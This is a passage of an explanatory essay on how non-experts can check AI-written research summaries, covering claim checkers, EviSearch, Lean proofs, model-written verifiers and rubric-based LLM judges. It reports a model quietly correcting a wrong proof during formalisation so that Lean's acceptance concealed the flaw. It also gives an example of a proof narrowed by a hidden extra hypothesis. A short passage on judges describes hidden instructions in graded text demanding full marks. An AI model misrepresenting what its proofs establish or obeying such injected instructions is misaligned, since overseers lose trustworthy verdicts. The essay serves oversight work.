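One response is to rate the sources as well as the claims. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits chatbots' answers into small units and records whether the support for each comes from a credible or non-credible source. This would expose an answer that relies on a supplement seller's website, but it would help less with the badly designed trial, which might have appeared in a respected journal.

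*When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends looking at the study's design, age and population, and at the authority of the institution behind it. The manager can find out when a trial took place and how old its patients were, but to judge whether the dose was fair, she would need the haematologist's help or a reliable clinical guideline that states the proper dose.

### How errors add up in a long answer

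Small error rates matter more as an answer gets longer. Suppose an answer makes twenty claims, each 97% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With sixty claims, it is about 16%.

Real errors probably cluster in some answers rather than occurring independently. In SourceCheckup, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, about half of two-statement answers would contain one, and longer answers would do so much more often. The overall percentage doesn't show which answers have the errors, so each new answer still needs its own check.

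The checker makes mistakes too. Suppose the treatment summary and its appendix contain 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong claims and raises a false alarm on 5% of the right ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Right claims (190) | Wrong claims (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags** | 9.5 | 9 |
| **Checker passes** | 180.5 | 1 |

The checker flags about 18 of the 200 claims, and half of those flags are false alarms. The flags are still useful, because someone can examine 18 claims instead of 200, and only about one in 180 of the unflagged claims is wrong. But deleting every flagged claim automatically would be a mistake, because it would remove as many right claims as wrong ones.

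False alarms become a larger share of the flags as the answers improve. If only 2 of the 200 claims were wrong, the same checker would raise about 12 flags, 10 of them false. A reviewer who keeps finding that flagged claims are correct may start to dismiss flags without checking them.

### EviSearch and clinical-trial tables

Systematic reviewers usually copy the main facts about each trial into a table before they compare the trials. This work suits evidence checking because each cell has a defined question and the answer should be in one document. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) automated the copying for prostate cancer trials, using a table of 133 columns that included patient characteristics, survival and side effects.

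Two AI agents fill in the table separately. One reads the whole publication, including images of its pages, while the other searches the text for relevant pages. A third agent makes its own attempt, then sees the other two sets of answers and chooses the final values. A verifier also reads the page cited for each value. It has to answer the column's question itself before comparing its answer with the proposed one. Otherwise it might approve a number just because it appears on the page, even if it refers to a different group of patients.

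EviSearch scored 91.70% against tables that clinicians had filled in, slightly below the 92.27% of the searching agent on its own, so the extra agents did not make the table more accurate. They did help identify which cells people should check. Ahuja and colleagues sent cells to human review if the first two agents disagreed or the verifier could not confirm the value. These cells made up 15.6% of the table, and reviewing them would raise the score to 95.22%. Reviewing the same number of the searching agent's cells at random would raise its score only to 93.47%. Both projected scores assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the cells reviewed, and a language model did the scoring.

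The flags were much less precise than in the invented example. Only 27% of the flagged cells contained an error, and only 40% of all the errors were in flagged cells. For a trial with 133 cells, a person would review about 21 cells and find about six errors, but miss roughly eight in the cells not reviewed.

Many of the missed errors were in cells that both agents had left empty. If people also reviewed those cells, the score would reach 98.04%, but they would have to read 63% of the table. Most of the remaining errors would be in cells where the agents agreed and the verifier confirmed the value. Some of these may be mistakes in the clinicians' tables, since an audit found that 0.8% of the official values contradicted their own sources. The agents and the verifier also probably made some of the same mistakes, because they all ran on the same language model.

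Ahuja and colleagues also tried letting the verifier block any value it could not confirm, but 53% of the values it blocked were correct. The verifier had often missed information that was in the source, so a "not found" label is a better reason to ask a person to check a claim than to reject it.

### From single claims to whole papers

EviSearch has the advantage that its questions and the document it reads are chosen in advance. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) surveys tests in which AI checkers lose these advantages one by one.

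In SciFact, the simplest task, the checker receives a single scientific claim, finds abstracts that support or refute it, and picks out the relevant sentences. In SciFact-Open, the checker must search a much larger and more varied collection. This is substantially harder, partly because the evidence may match the claim only in part. A study of knee replacements, for instance, might bear on a claim about all joint surgery without settling it.

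CLAIM-Bench uses full AI research papers and does not supply the claims, so the checker has to identify them, find evidence that may be spread over several sections, and decide whether the evidence and the claim match. Checkers that find more of the correct links between claims and evidence also tend to propose more false ones.

In SPOT, the checker looks for significant errors in whole published manuscripts. Ma reports that models missed many of the errors and raised many false alarms. The models also had low accuracy on REPRO-Bench, where they judge whether a social science paper's results agree with the data and code released with it.

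These benchmarks use different papers, models and scores, so they can't show exactly how fast performance falls. SPOT and REPRO-Bench date from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. But Ma's explanation for the difficulty doesn't depend on a particular model. An author knows which evidence supports each claim and which assumptions connect them, but a paper presents all this as continuous text and leaves many of the connections unstated. Every reader, human or AI, must reconstruct those connections before checking whether they hold.

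### Why a synthesis can pass every check

The treatment summary draws one conclusion from thirty papers. "The department should change its blood thinner" probably doesn't appear in any of the trials. A checker that looks for a supporting passage will label the recommendation "not found" even if it is an excellent reading of the evidence. If one paper does recommend the change, the checker may label it "supported" even if the other twenty-nine provide evidence against it.

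To judge the recommendation properly, the checker would have to decide how much weight to give each trial, as the haematologist would. Someone could check every number behind this judgment and still not know whether it was sound.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because a checker that tests claims cannot test a missing one. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) gives an example from the debate about AI and jobs. McKinsey's research institute estimated in 2024 that generative AI might take over up to 30% of work hours by 2030. A later study of about 25,000 Danish workers found no significant change in hours or wages within the first year of using chatbots. The two findings are compatible because they concern different periods and tools, but a summary that cited only one finding would give a very different impression from a summary that cited both,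 and either could pass a check of every claim.

An omission in EviSearch left an empty cell, but a prose summary has no fixed set of columns, so the missing trial leaves no gap for the manager to notice. She can look for omissions by comparing the summary's reference list with a clinical trial register or the references in an older systematic review. This would catch a large trial the model overlooked, if the other list included it.

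Shafqat and colleagues compared four AI systems on the separate stages of a review, using 244 documents about AI and work and verdicts from two experts. GPT-5 was best at finding the documents that belonged in the review, but it missed about 8% of them. The systems copied titles and publication sources correctly more than 90% of the time. Performance fell most when they had to interpret studies and combine evidence across sources. The systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but these later stages also require the judgments that are hardest to check against a document.

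To make checking easier, Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links claims to their evidence and assumptions. Software could then flag claims with no evidence attached, and a reviewer could challenge one link without reconstructing the whole argument. Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time. A blueprint would also be limited to the evidence its author chose to include.

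### Whether people use the checks

All of these methods leave some decisions to a person, who may approve what they see without checking it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They built CoSLR, which helps researchers write systematic reviews and makes them confirm its search strategy, choice of papers and final report.

Sixty-three people, most of them with software engineering backgrounds, tried the system for about 15 minutes. They then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (34.9%) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, 22 were neutral and 19 chose 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more.

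Islam and colleagues interpret the 22 high trust ratings as a willingness to accept unverified reviews. This is limited evidence, because they asked about trust and did not observe whether anyone skipped a check. People might also be more careful with a real review than in a short trial of new software. Even so, a third of the participants expressed high trust before they had enough time to find out whether the system was reliable.

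Proper checking takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, people spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers, which covered only background questions. But spending more time doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. In Recchia's experiment, online research made participants more confident in wrong answers.

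Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more work from users at the stages where an error would do the most harm. For example, a user might have to open a cited source or check particular claims against it before approving a final report. They have not tested this design. The hospital could require the manager to open the trials behind the main recommendation and record the figures for clots and bleeding before she approves the summary.

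## Using proofs, code and other exact checks

When the manager copies figures from a trial, she still relies on her own reading of it. A program can check some claims by fixed rules instead. Such an *exact check* requires no human judgment to reach a verdict, and anyone who repeats it on the same input should get the same result.

The strictest example is a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A *test suite* runs software on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A statistical script uses data to calculate a result, such as the overall reduction in clots across the trials in the treatment summary. Anyone with the data can rerun the script and compare the result with the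 reported figure.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the *claim* the author states, the *artefact* the computer runs and the *verdict* the tool reports. A well-tested tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it does not show that the artefact expresses the claim. An AI system often writes the artefact from the author's text and can change the meaning when it does.

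| Artefact | What a pass establishes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the author's claim |
| Test suite | The software gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs | Whether it does what the user needs on other inputs |
| Statistical script | The figures are right for this data and this model | Whether the author described the same data and model |

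Sometimes the claim itself has two meanings. Eigner and colleagues tried their method on the statement that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the statement is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. They disproved the first reading in Lean and proved the second, but only the statement's author can say which was meant.

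Using several tools does not solve this problem. If they all test the same misreading, they will all agree.

### A theorem with an extra condition

Suppose a model claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is a prime number for every natural number *n*. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime. The model then submits a Lean proof of this theorem:

`theorem always_prime (n : ℕ) (h : n < 40) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)`

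The part in the second pair of brackets is a hypothesis, which limits the theorem to numbers below 40. The proof goes through the forty cases one by one, and Lean correctly accepts it, because the formula gives a prime in each case. The name `always_prime` has no effect on what Lean checks, and the claim that the formula always gives a prime is false. When *n* is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

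Similar mismatches occur in serious work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it assumes more and proves a weaker result.

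The main theorem may still be true. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided its final statement is the right one, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma can't.

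A formal proof that passes the checker can hide a mistake in the argument it is supposed to check. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean's acceptance was no evidence that the original argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues explain that a model is strongly encouraged to make such repairs when it must keep revising its code until Lean accepts it.

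They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, so no software can be right about every translation. This result concerns the worst case, and a careful mathematician can still compare most ordinary theorems with their formal versions. But mistakes do not seem rare in practice. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Reviewers found many incorrectly formalised statements.

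### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

In October, only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to its repository. This figure counts results rather than manuscripts. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had included a Lean proof for each of its ten results. OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math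 problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

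Three withdrawals out of 722 do not show that the error rate is low, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts closely in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Infobae's late-November account names no result in the collection that outside mathematicians had confirmed by then.

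Some of the papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof is most valuable in such a case, because a reader who only wants to know whether the result is true can skip the argument and read just the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

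The overseer still has to check the definitions, however many programs have checked the proof. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean proof passed three independently written checkers, though nobody had publicly documented a full review by human mathematicians. Passing three checkers makes it very unlikely that a software bug let a bad proof through, but it doesn't show that the code defines VP and VNP correctly.

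### Asking a model to write the check

Most questions have no ready-made test suite. An overseer could ask a model to write one, but the program has to accept every correct answer, including those in an unexpected form. For instance, a program that checks a recommended dose should accept both "10 mg once daily" and "10 mg every 24 hours".

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write such programs, which it calls verifiers. The researchers asked 19 models to write a verifier for each of 222 tasks, without showing them the reference solutions. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated environment, or repairing code. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

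Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 95% of invalid solutions and accepting 67% of valid ones. Longer reasoning barely changed its overall score.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, about 90% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Roughly a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers did this. An overseer using one would see it reject every wrong answer, and might conclude that the model being tested could not do the task.

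In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the rules allowed. The verifier then rejected all nine valid solutions that used the query. The model had tested the verifier on its own sample solution, but that solution did not include the query and never passed. In other cases, the sample solution passed because it shared the verifier's mistaken assumption.

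Running a verifier on one known correct answer would therefore expose many of the worst failures, and running it on a second correct answer in a different form would expose others. Yin and colleagues recommend such tests but have not measured how much they help. Their tasks also differ from expert questions in medicine or law, where it is often much harder to list everything a correct answer may contain.

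People write faulty verifiers too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks. In 35 of these, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

### Letting a person approve only the assumptions

Unlike a prose argument, a Lean proof must state every assumption in its code, where a person can find it. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, propose dividing the work accordingly. A model turns a scientific question into a mathematical one, lists its assumptions and writes a Lean proof of the answer. Lean checks the reasoning. A scientist reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and sends the work back if any of them is unacceptable.

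In one of their examples, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50, and the task is to find the probability that the next ball is black. An informal solution may not mention whether the drawn balls go back into the box. If the box started with 40 black balls, the probability is 80% with the drawn balls put back and 75% without them. Lean would accept a correct calculation of either figure, so the scientist has to notice which assumption the model made.

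Medvedev and colleagues tried the method with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on this and three other tasks: estimating the fish in a lake, deciding when to salt heating water, and predicting how fast coffee cools. Both models reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four. The scientist read 16 to 97 lines per task, while the full proofs ran from 115 to 428. On the salt question, each model needed five rounds of human review. The experiment shows that the division of labour is possible on small problems, but it did not measure how often a reviewer would approve a bad assumption. The reviewer also has to be able to read Lean.

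Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from given statements, but most theories in empirical fields do not follow logically from the observations that support them. For example, no number of trials logically proves that a drug is safer. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that such a claim can become a theorem only if someone adds assumptions, such as a probability model for the data.

In the treatment summary, the added assumptions would include that the trial patients resemble the department's patients, that the investigators gave the older drug at a fair dose, and that preventing one clot justifies a certain number of extra bleeds. Given these assumptions, Lean could confirm that the department should change its drug. But the manager needed the haematologist to judge these very assumptions. The method could save the haematologist a good deal of time by doing the calculations and giving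 her a definite list to review, but the manager still could not approve that list without her. The proof also would not reveal a trial that the model had overlooked.

### What a non-expert can check

The manager can still do useful work on the artefact. Suppose the summary comes with a script that combines the trials and reports that the new drug halves the rate of clots. Before she opens the script, she should write down exactly what the summary claims, including the patients, the two drugs, the outcome and the figure. Eigner and colleagues recommend settling the claim first so that nobody can later replace it with an easier one.

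She can then compare the claim with the script's inputs. If the summary relies on thirty studies and the data file contains twenty-four, she should ask why. She can also look for patients the script leaves out and check a few of the numbers against the published trials. If she can't read the code, she can ask a model that has not seen the summary to describe in plain words what the script calculates, then compare this description with her own note. A mismatch gives her a specific question to ask, but a match is only weak reassurance because the description may also contain errors.

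She can also change an input that should affect the result. If she swaps the labels of the two drugs, the result should reverse. If it stays the same, the script is not using the labels, and someone may have typed in the answer. With a test suite, she should confirm that the tests ran, then try one answer she knows is wrong and two correct ones in different forms.

In a Lean proof, the word `sorry` marks an unproved gap, and the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms the proof relies on. Eigner and colleagues count a result as proved only if it has no `sorry` and relies on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Someone should also check that each of the theorem's hypotheses appears in the original claim. In the example about primes, a reader who knows no number theory could still ask where "less than 40" came from.

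## Writing rubrics and structured prompts for the judge

The haematologist can decide whether the trials gave the older blood thinner at a fair dose, which no program with fixed rules can do. But she doesn't have time to read every summary the hospital's departments produce. She could instead write down once what she looks for, and a model judge could apply her list to each new summary. Such a list of criteria is a *rubric*. The judge usually receives it in a *structured prompt*, an instruction to make a judgment in fixed, named steps.

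Examiners used rubrics long before language models existed, because experts often disagree when they grade without one. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a rubric. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Rubrics reduce such disagreement. In one German mock law exam that Nagl cites, graded from 0 to 18, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a rubric and 2.94 with one.

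### From an expert's judgment to a list of criteria

If asked what makes a good treatment summary, the haematologist will probably say that it should be balanced and thorough, which gives a model judge little to work with. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how interviewers at the company Forum AI show experts actual AI answers and ask what they noticed, what they compared each answer with and what would have changed their verdict. The interviewers then look for standards that several experts share, so that the rubric doesn't just record one person's opinions.

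When shown two summaries, the haematologist might say she trusts one less because it never mentions the dose of the older drug. Her reason then has to become a criterion the judge can check. "States whether the main trials gave the older drug at the guideline dose" leaves the judge much less to decide than "Discusses dosing appropriately". Nagl reports that judges and experts agree better on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales. Some of that agreement arises because a yes-or-no criterion discards information, such as the difference between a passing mention and a careful discussion.

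The haematologist then gives each criterion a weight. Here is a short invented rubric, applied to two summaries:

| Criterion | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether the main trials gave the older drug at the guideline dose | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reports clots and deaths, not only laboratory values | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the rate of major bleeding for both drugs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
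| Compares the trial patients' age and kidney function with the department's | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discusses the largest trial, which found no advantage | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recommends the new drug for patients with kidney failure, for whom it is unsafe | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total** | **20** | **11 (55%)** | **14 (70%)** |

The percentage is the number of points earned divided by the number available, the same calculation that *PLawBench* (2026) uses for Chinese legal tasks. It ranks Summary B first, even though B recommends a drug that could kill some of the department's patients. Points earned on other criteria can make up for a dangerous error. Nagl recommends that examiners decide in advance which errors should lower the grade or fail an answer whatever its other merits. The haematologist could make the last criterion grounds for automatic failure.

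A rubric can also be unfair to a sound answer that its author did not foresee. Suppose four of ten points are for deciding whether to change the drug and six are for explaining how to move patients onto the new one. A summary that argues well against the change has no reason to explain the move. It can't score more than 40% if it is marked out of ten, but if it is marked out of four, it can reach 100% for much less work. Nagl, who gives a legal version of this example, concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for comparing the two routes, and that answers taking a route nobody foresaw should go to the examiner.

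### What the prompt should make the judge do

A structured prompt for this rubric could take the criteria one at a time. The judge first decides whether the criterion applies. *PReMISE* (2026), which concerns rubrics for model judges, uses a separate prompt for this step to check whether an answer to the question could clearly succeed or fail on the criterion. The judge then quotes any passage that meets the criterion and marks the criterion as met, not met or uncertain. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the summary. It should also add up the points, because models sometimes add incorrectly.

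A quotation, like a citation, can be genuine and still not support the verdict. For example, a summary might mention the guideline dose only to dismiss it. When the judge decides that something is missing, it has no passage to quote, so Nagl suggests asking for a reason instead.

The text under review can also contain instructions addressed to the judge, such as a hidden request for full marks. In tests that Nagl cites, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across several rubric-based graders. Before relying on a judge, the hospital can therefore test it on answers with known results. An empty answer or a copy of the question should score close to zero. Padding a summary should not raise its score, and deleting a decisive reason should lower it.

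### Testing the judge against experts

Even a clear rubric needs testing with people and with the model that will apply it. Forum AI ran both tests on its rubric for AI answers about the news. Experts first defined six types of source, such as scholarly and commercial, and wrote a rule for recognising state-controlled outlets. Two experts who had not written the definitions then applied them independently, to test whether they made sense to others. On a held-out set of about 150 sources, their agreement was 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

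With the standards fixed, Goldfarb and colleagues adjusted the model judge to match the experts' labels as closely as possible. They used one set of labelled sources for this and kept the other for the final test, to avoid tuning the judge to the quirks of particular examples. On the held-out sources, the judge's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 for type and 0.97 for state control. On a separate test of whether whole answers were politically neutral, the judge scored 0.86.

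The judge was much worse at rating the sourcing of whole answers, where its scores correlated only 0.37 with the experts'. A hospital manager needs a verdict on a whole summary, so high agreement on single criteria should not reassure her too much.

Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents write rubrics from unlabelled example answers. On identifying bad sources, the agents' agreement with experts was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. This suggests that the experts contributed something the models could not supply. However, the agents had only one round of revision and no expert labels, so the expert-guided judge may have done better because of the experts' standards, more tuning, or both. Forum AI also tested its own method, and only on news.

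In medicine, the best-known test is HealthBench (2025), which scores health answers against criteria written by physicians. According to Nagl, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on 34 criteria fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. Physicians had reached a consensus on these criteria, so the result is weaker evidence about a criterion that one haematologist has written for one question.

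A detailed prompt doesn't guarantee a good judge. On German law exams, GPT-5 agreed with human graders most when it had both the grading scheme and a sample solution, but adding them lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. *Savaal* (2025), which generates questions to test readers' understanding of long documents, compared GPT-4o's ratings of 420 questions with those of human experts. GPT-4o rarely gave low ratings, and extensive work on the prompt, including automatic optimisation, did not bring its ratings closer to the experts'.

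The way the tester measures agreement also matters, because a judge that grades every answer three points too high correlates perfectly with the experts but may pass every answer that should narrowly fail. If the hospital plans to use the judge on new questions, the held-out set should include new questions, not just new answers to old ones.

### A judge that passed three failing judgments

An LLM judge can differ widely from experts even when it has their criteria, as an exam in Poland shows. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model, the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The exam requires candidates to write a judgment on an invented case. The official committee marked the three models' judgments. GPT-4o, given the correct legal analysis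 and criteria from the committee's documents, then marked them too.

| Author of the judgment | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Same: GPT-4o | Total out of 100: committee | Same: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee said that fundamental errors would have disqualified all three judgments anyway. Some cited provisions that do not exist or do not apply. GPT-4o missed most of these errors and barely distinguished the best judgment from the worst. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's. The committee members admitted that the texts had looked legally valid to them too until they read them closely.

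Three texts and one judge from 2024 are weak evidence about current models. The criteria may also have been part of the problem. The criterion "Legal provisions, up to 30 points" covers whether the author used existing, necessary and applicable law, but doesn't list the provisions that a correct judgment needs. A more specific rubric, together with a check that each cited article exists, might have caught some of the errors, but Karp and colleagues did not test this.

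### When judges reward what experts already know

A judge can also be consistent and well instructed and still value something that experts don't. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, examined this in summaries of large collections of documents. The researchers wrote structured prompts for four operations: uncovering assumptions, noticing what is missing, finding patterns and challenging an argument from the opposite side. They compared the resulting analyses with those from a single ordinary prompt, using 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

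Claude Opus 4.6 judges scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher than the ordinary ones. Judges based on GPT-5.2 scored them 9.4% to 25.3% higher, and judges based on GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored them 7.6% to 26.9% higher. Four human experts also compared the two versions without knowing which method had produced which text. Two preferred the ordinary version because it was more concrete and stuck more closely to the facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

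The researchers think this happens because model judges reward an analysis for making implicit things explicit, while experts want to learn something new. Specialist literature leaves much unsaid because everyone in the field already knows it, so an analysis that states these assumptions will seem insightful to another model but obvious to a surgeon. The model judges rated uncovering assumptions more highly than any other feature, and the experts who preferred the ordinary version complained that the other one stated the obvious.

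Four experts across three fields are too few to establish this explanation. Three of them had a preference, and only one favoured the structured version. Even if three-quarters of all such experts favoured it, about one in six samples of three would include no more than one who did. With so few people per field, nobody can tell whether the split reflects their specialties or their personal tastes.

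When the researchers also removed the scoring criteria and simply asked models to choose the better analysis, the models chose the structured one 96.2% of the time. The wording of the rubric therefore probably did not cause the preference, but the models could have been consistent because the structured analyses really were better in some respect. It also matters who will read the summary. For example, the assumption that trial patients are usually healthier than hospital patients may bore the haematologist but be what the manager needs to hear. If the hospital wants the judge to measure novelty for specialists, it should ask specialists to mark which statements were new to them and test the judge against those marks.

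### Why a model may leave criteria out

The haematologist could save time by having a model draft the rubric, but a model that judges listed items well may still draft a poor list. If the rubric includes a criterion that the summary discuss the largest trial, the judge only has to look for that trial. To write that criterion, a model has to think of the trial itself, and a summary that omits the trial won't remind it. If the same model wrote the summary, it may leave the trial out of both, and the summary would then lose no marks for the omission.

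*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a related weakness in judges of AI-written notes from medical consultations. The judges could confirm what a note contained but tended to miss what it left out. One remedy split the work by having the checker answer questions about a list of facts. In an exploratory test on 38 pairs of notes, this method scored 0.83 at telling notes with an omission from their counterparts, where guessing would score 0.5. But it caught only 31% of the omissions when the false-alarm rate was about 9%.

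In the comparisons Nagl reviews, model-written rubrics performed worse than expert-written ones, and letting a model elaborate on human rubrics lowered agreement with human graders. Most of these models wrote without a reference solution, though one might have helped. In essay scoring, however, rubrics that a model refined using essays already scored by people performed as well as detailed human-written ones.

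The haematologist should probably write her own list before she reads the model's draft, so that she doesn't inherit its gaps. She could then add any good ideas from the draft and compare the result with a clinical guideline. This takes time. According to Nagl, experts spent about three hours on each item in PLawBench, including its rubric.

### Scores or preferences

Even a careful expert can't write a rubric that lists everything that makes an answer good. She may recognise the better of two summaries without being able to say why. An alternative is to ask experts which of two answers they prefer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the same pool of 51 practising lawyers.

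The researchers took 30 tasks from the kind of work that large American law firms do, such as revising a clause or analysing a court's order. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels by asking for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with an existing expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. This produced about 1,500 judgments of each kind.

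| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (chance = 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Pooling makes the difference look larger, because many slightly reliable votes can produce a reliable ranking. Individual lawyers still preferred the worse answer about a third of the time. Eight model judges also did better with preferences than with rubrics.

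Much of this advantage may come from length, since the answers intended to be better were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to the overall result, the rest of the advantage would give a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This comparison is rough. Longer answers may also have earned more rubric points, and a legal analysis may be longer because it covers more of the difficulties.

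The rubrics may also have been measuring something other than the differences between quality levels. On roughly three-quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, answers of different quality levels earned the same number of points. If a "good" answer and an "excellent" one both contain the required facts, a rubric that lists those facts is right to score them equally, even if one is better argued. *JudgmentBench* therefore shows that these rubrics recovered the quality differences poorly, but not that lawyers should abandon rubrics.

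*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) provides more evidence for preferences. Sixteen professors of contract law made 2,918 blind choices between short answers to students' questions, and preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. A model judge, Llama-4 Maverick, predicted the majority's choice about as reliably as the professor who most often agreed with the majority. Longer answers won more often here too, but length and other features of style did not explain the whole advantage. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the human ones as harmful to students. These flags add information to the preferences, because the better of two answers may still be harmful.

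### What speaks for each method

Preferences are quick to collect and can capture qualities that nobody has managed to define, such as persuasiveness or good judgment. They work well for ranking models, and developers can use them as training signals. The manager, however, has only one treatment summary. She could generate a second to compare it with, but learning that the first is better would not tell her whether to follow it.

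A rubric gives her reasons she can act on. If the judge reports that the summary never states the dose of the older drug, she can ask about the dose. She can also challenge one verdict without reopening the others, and she can see what the haematologist considered important. These advantages depend on the quality of the rubric. If it omits the largest trial and she stops checking because of the score, she is worse off than if she had no score.

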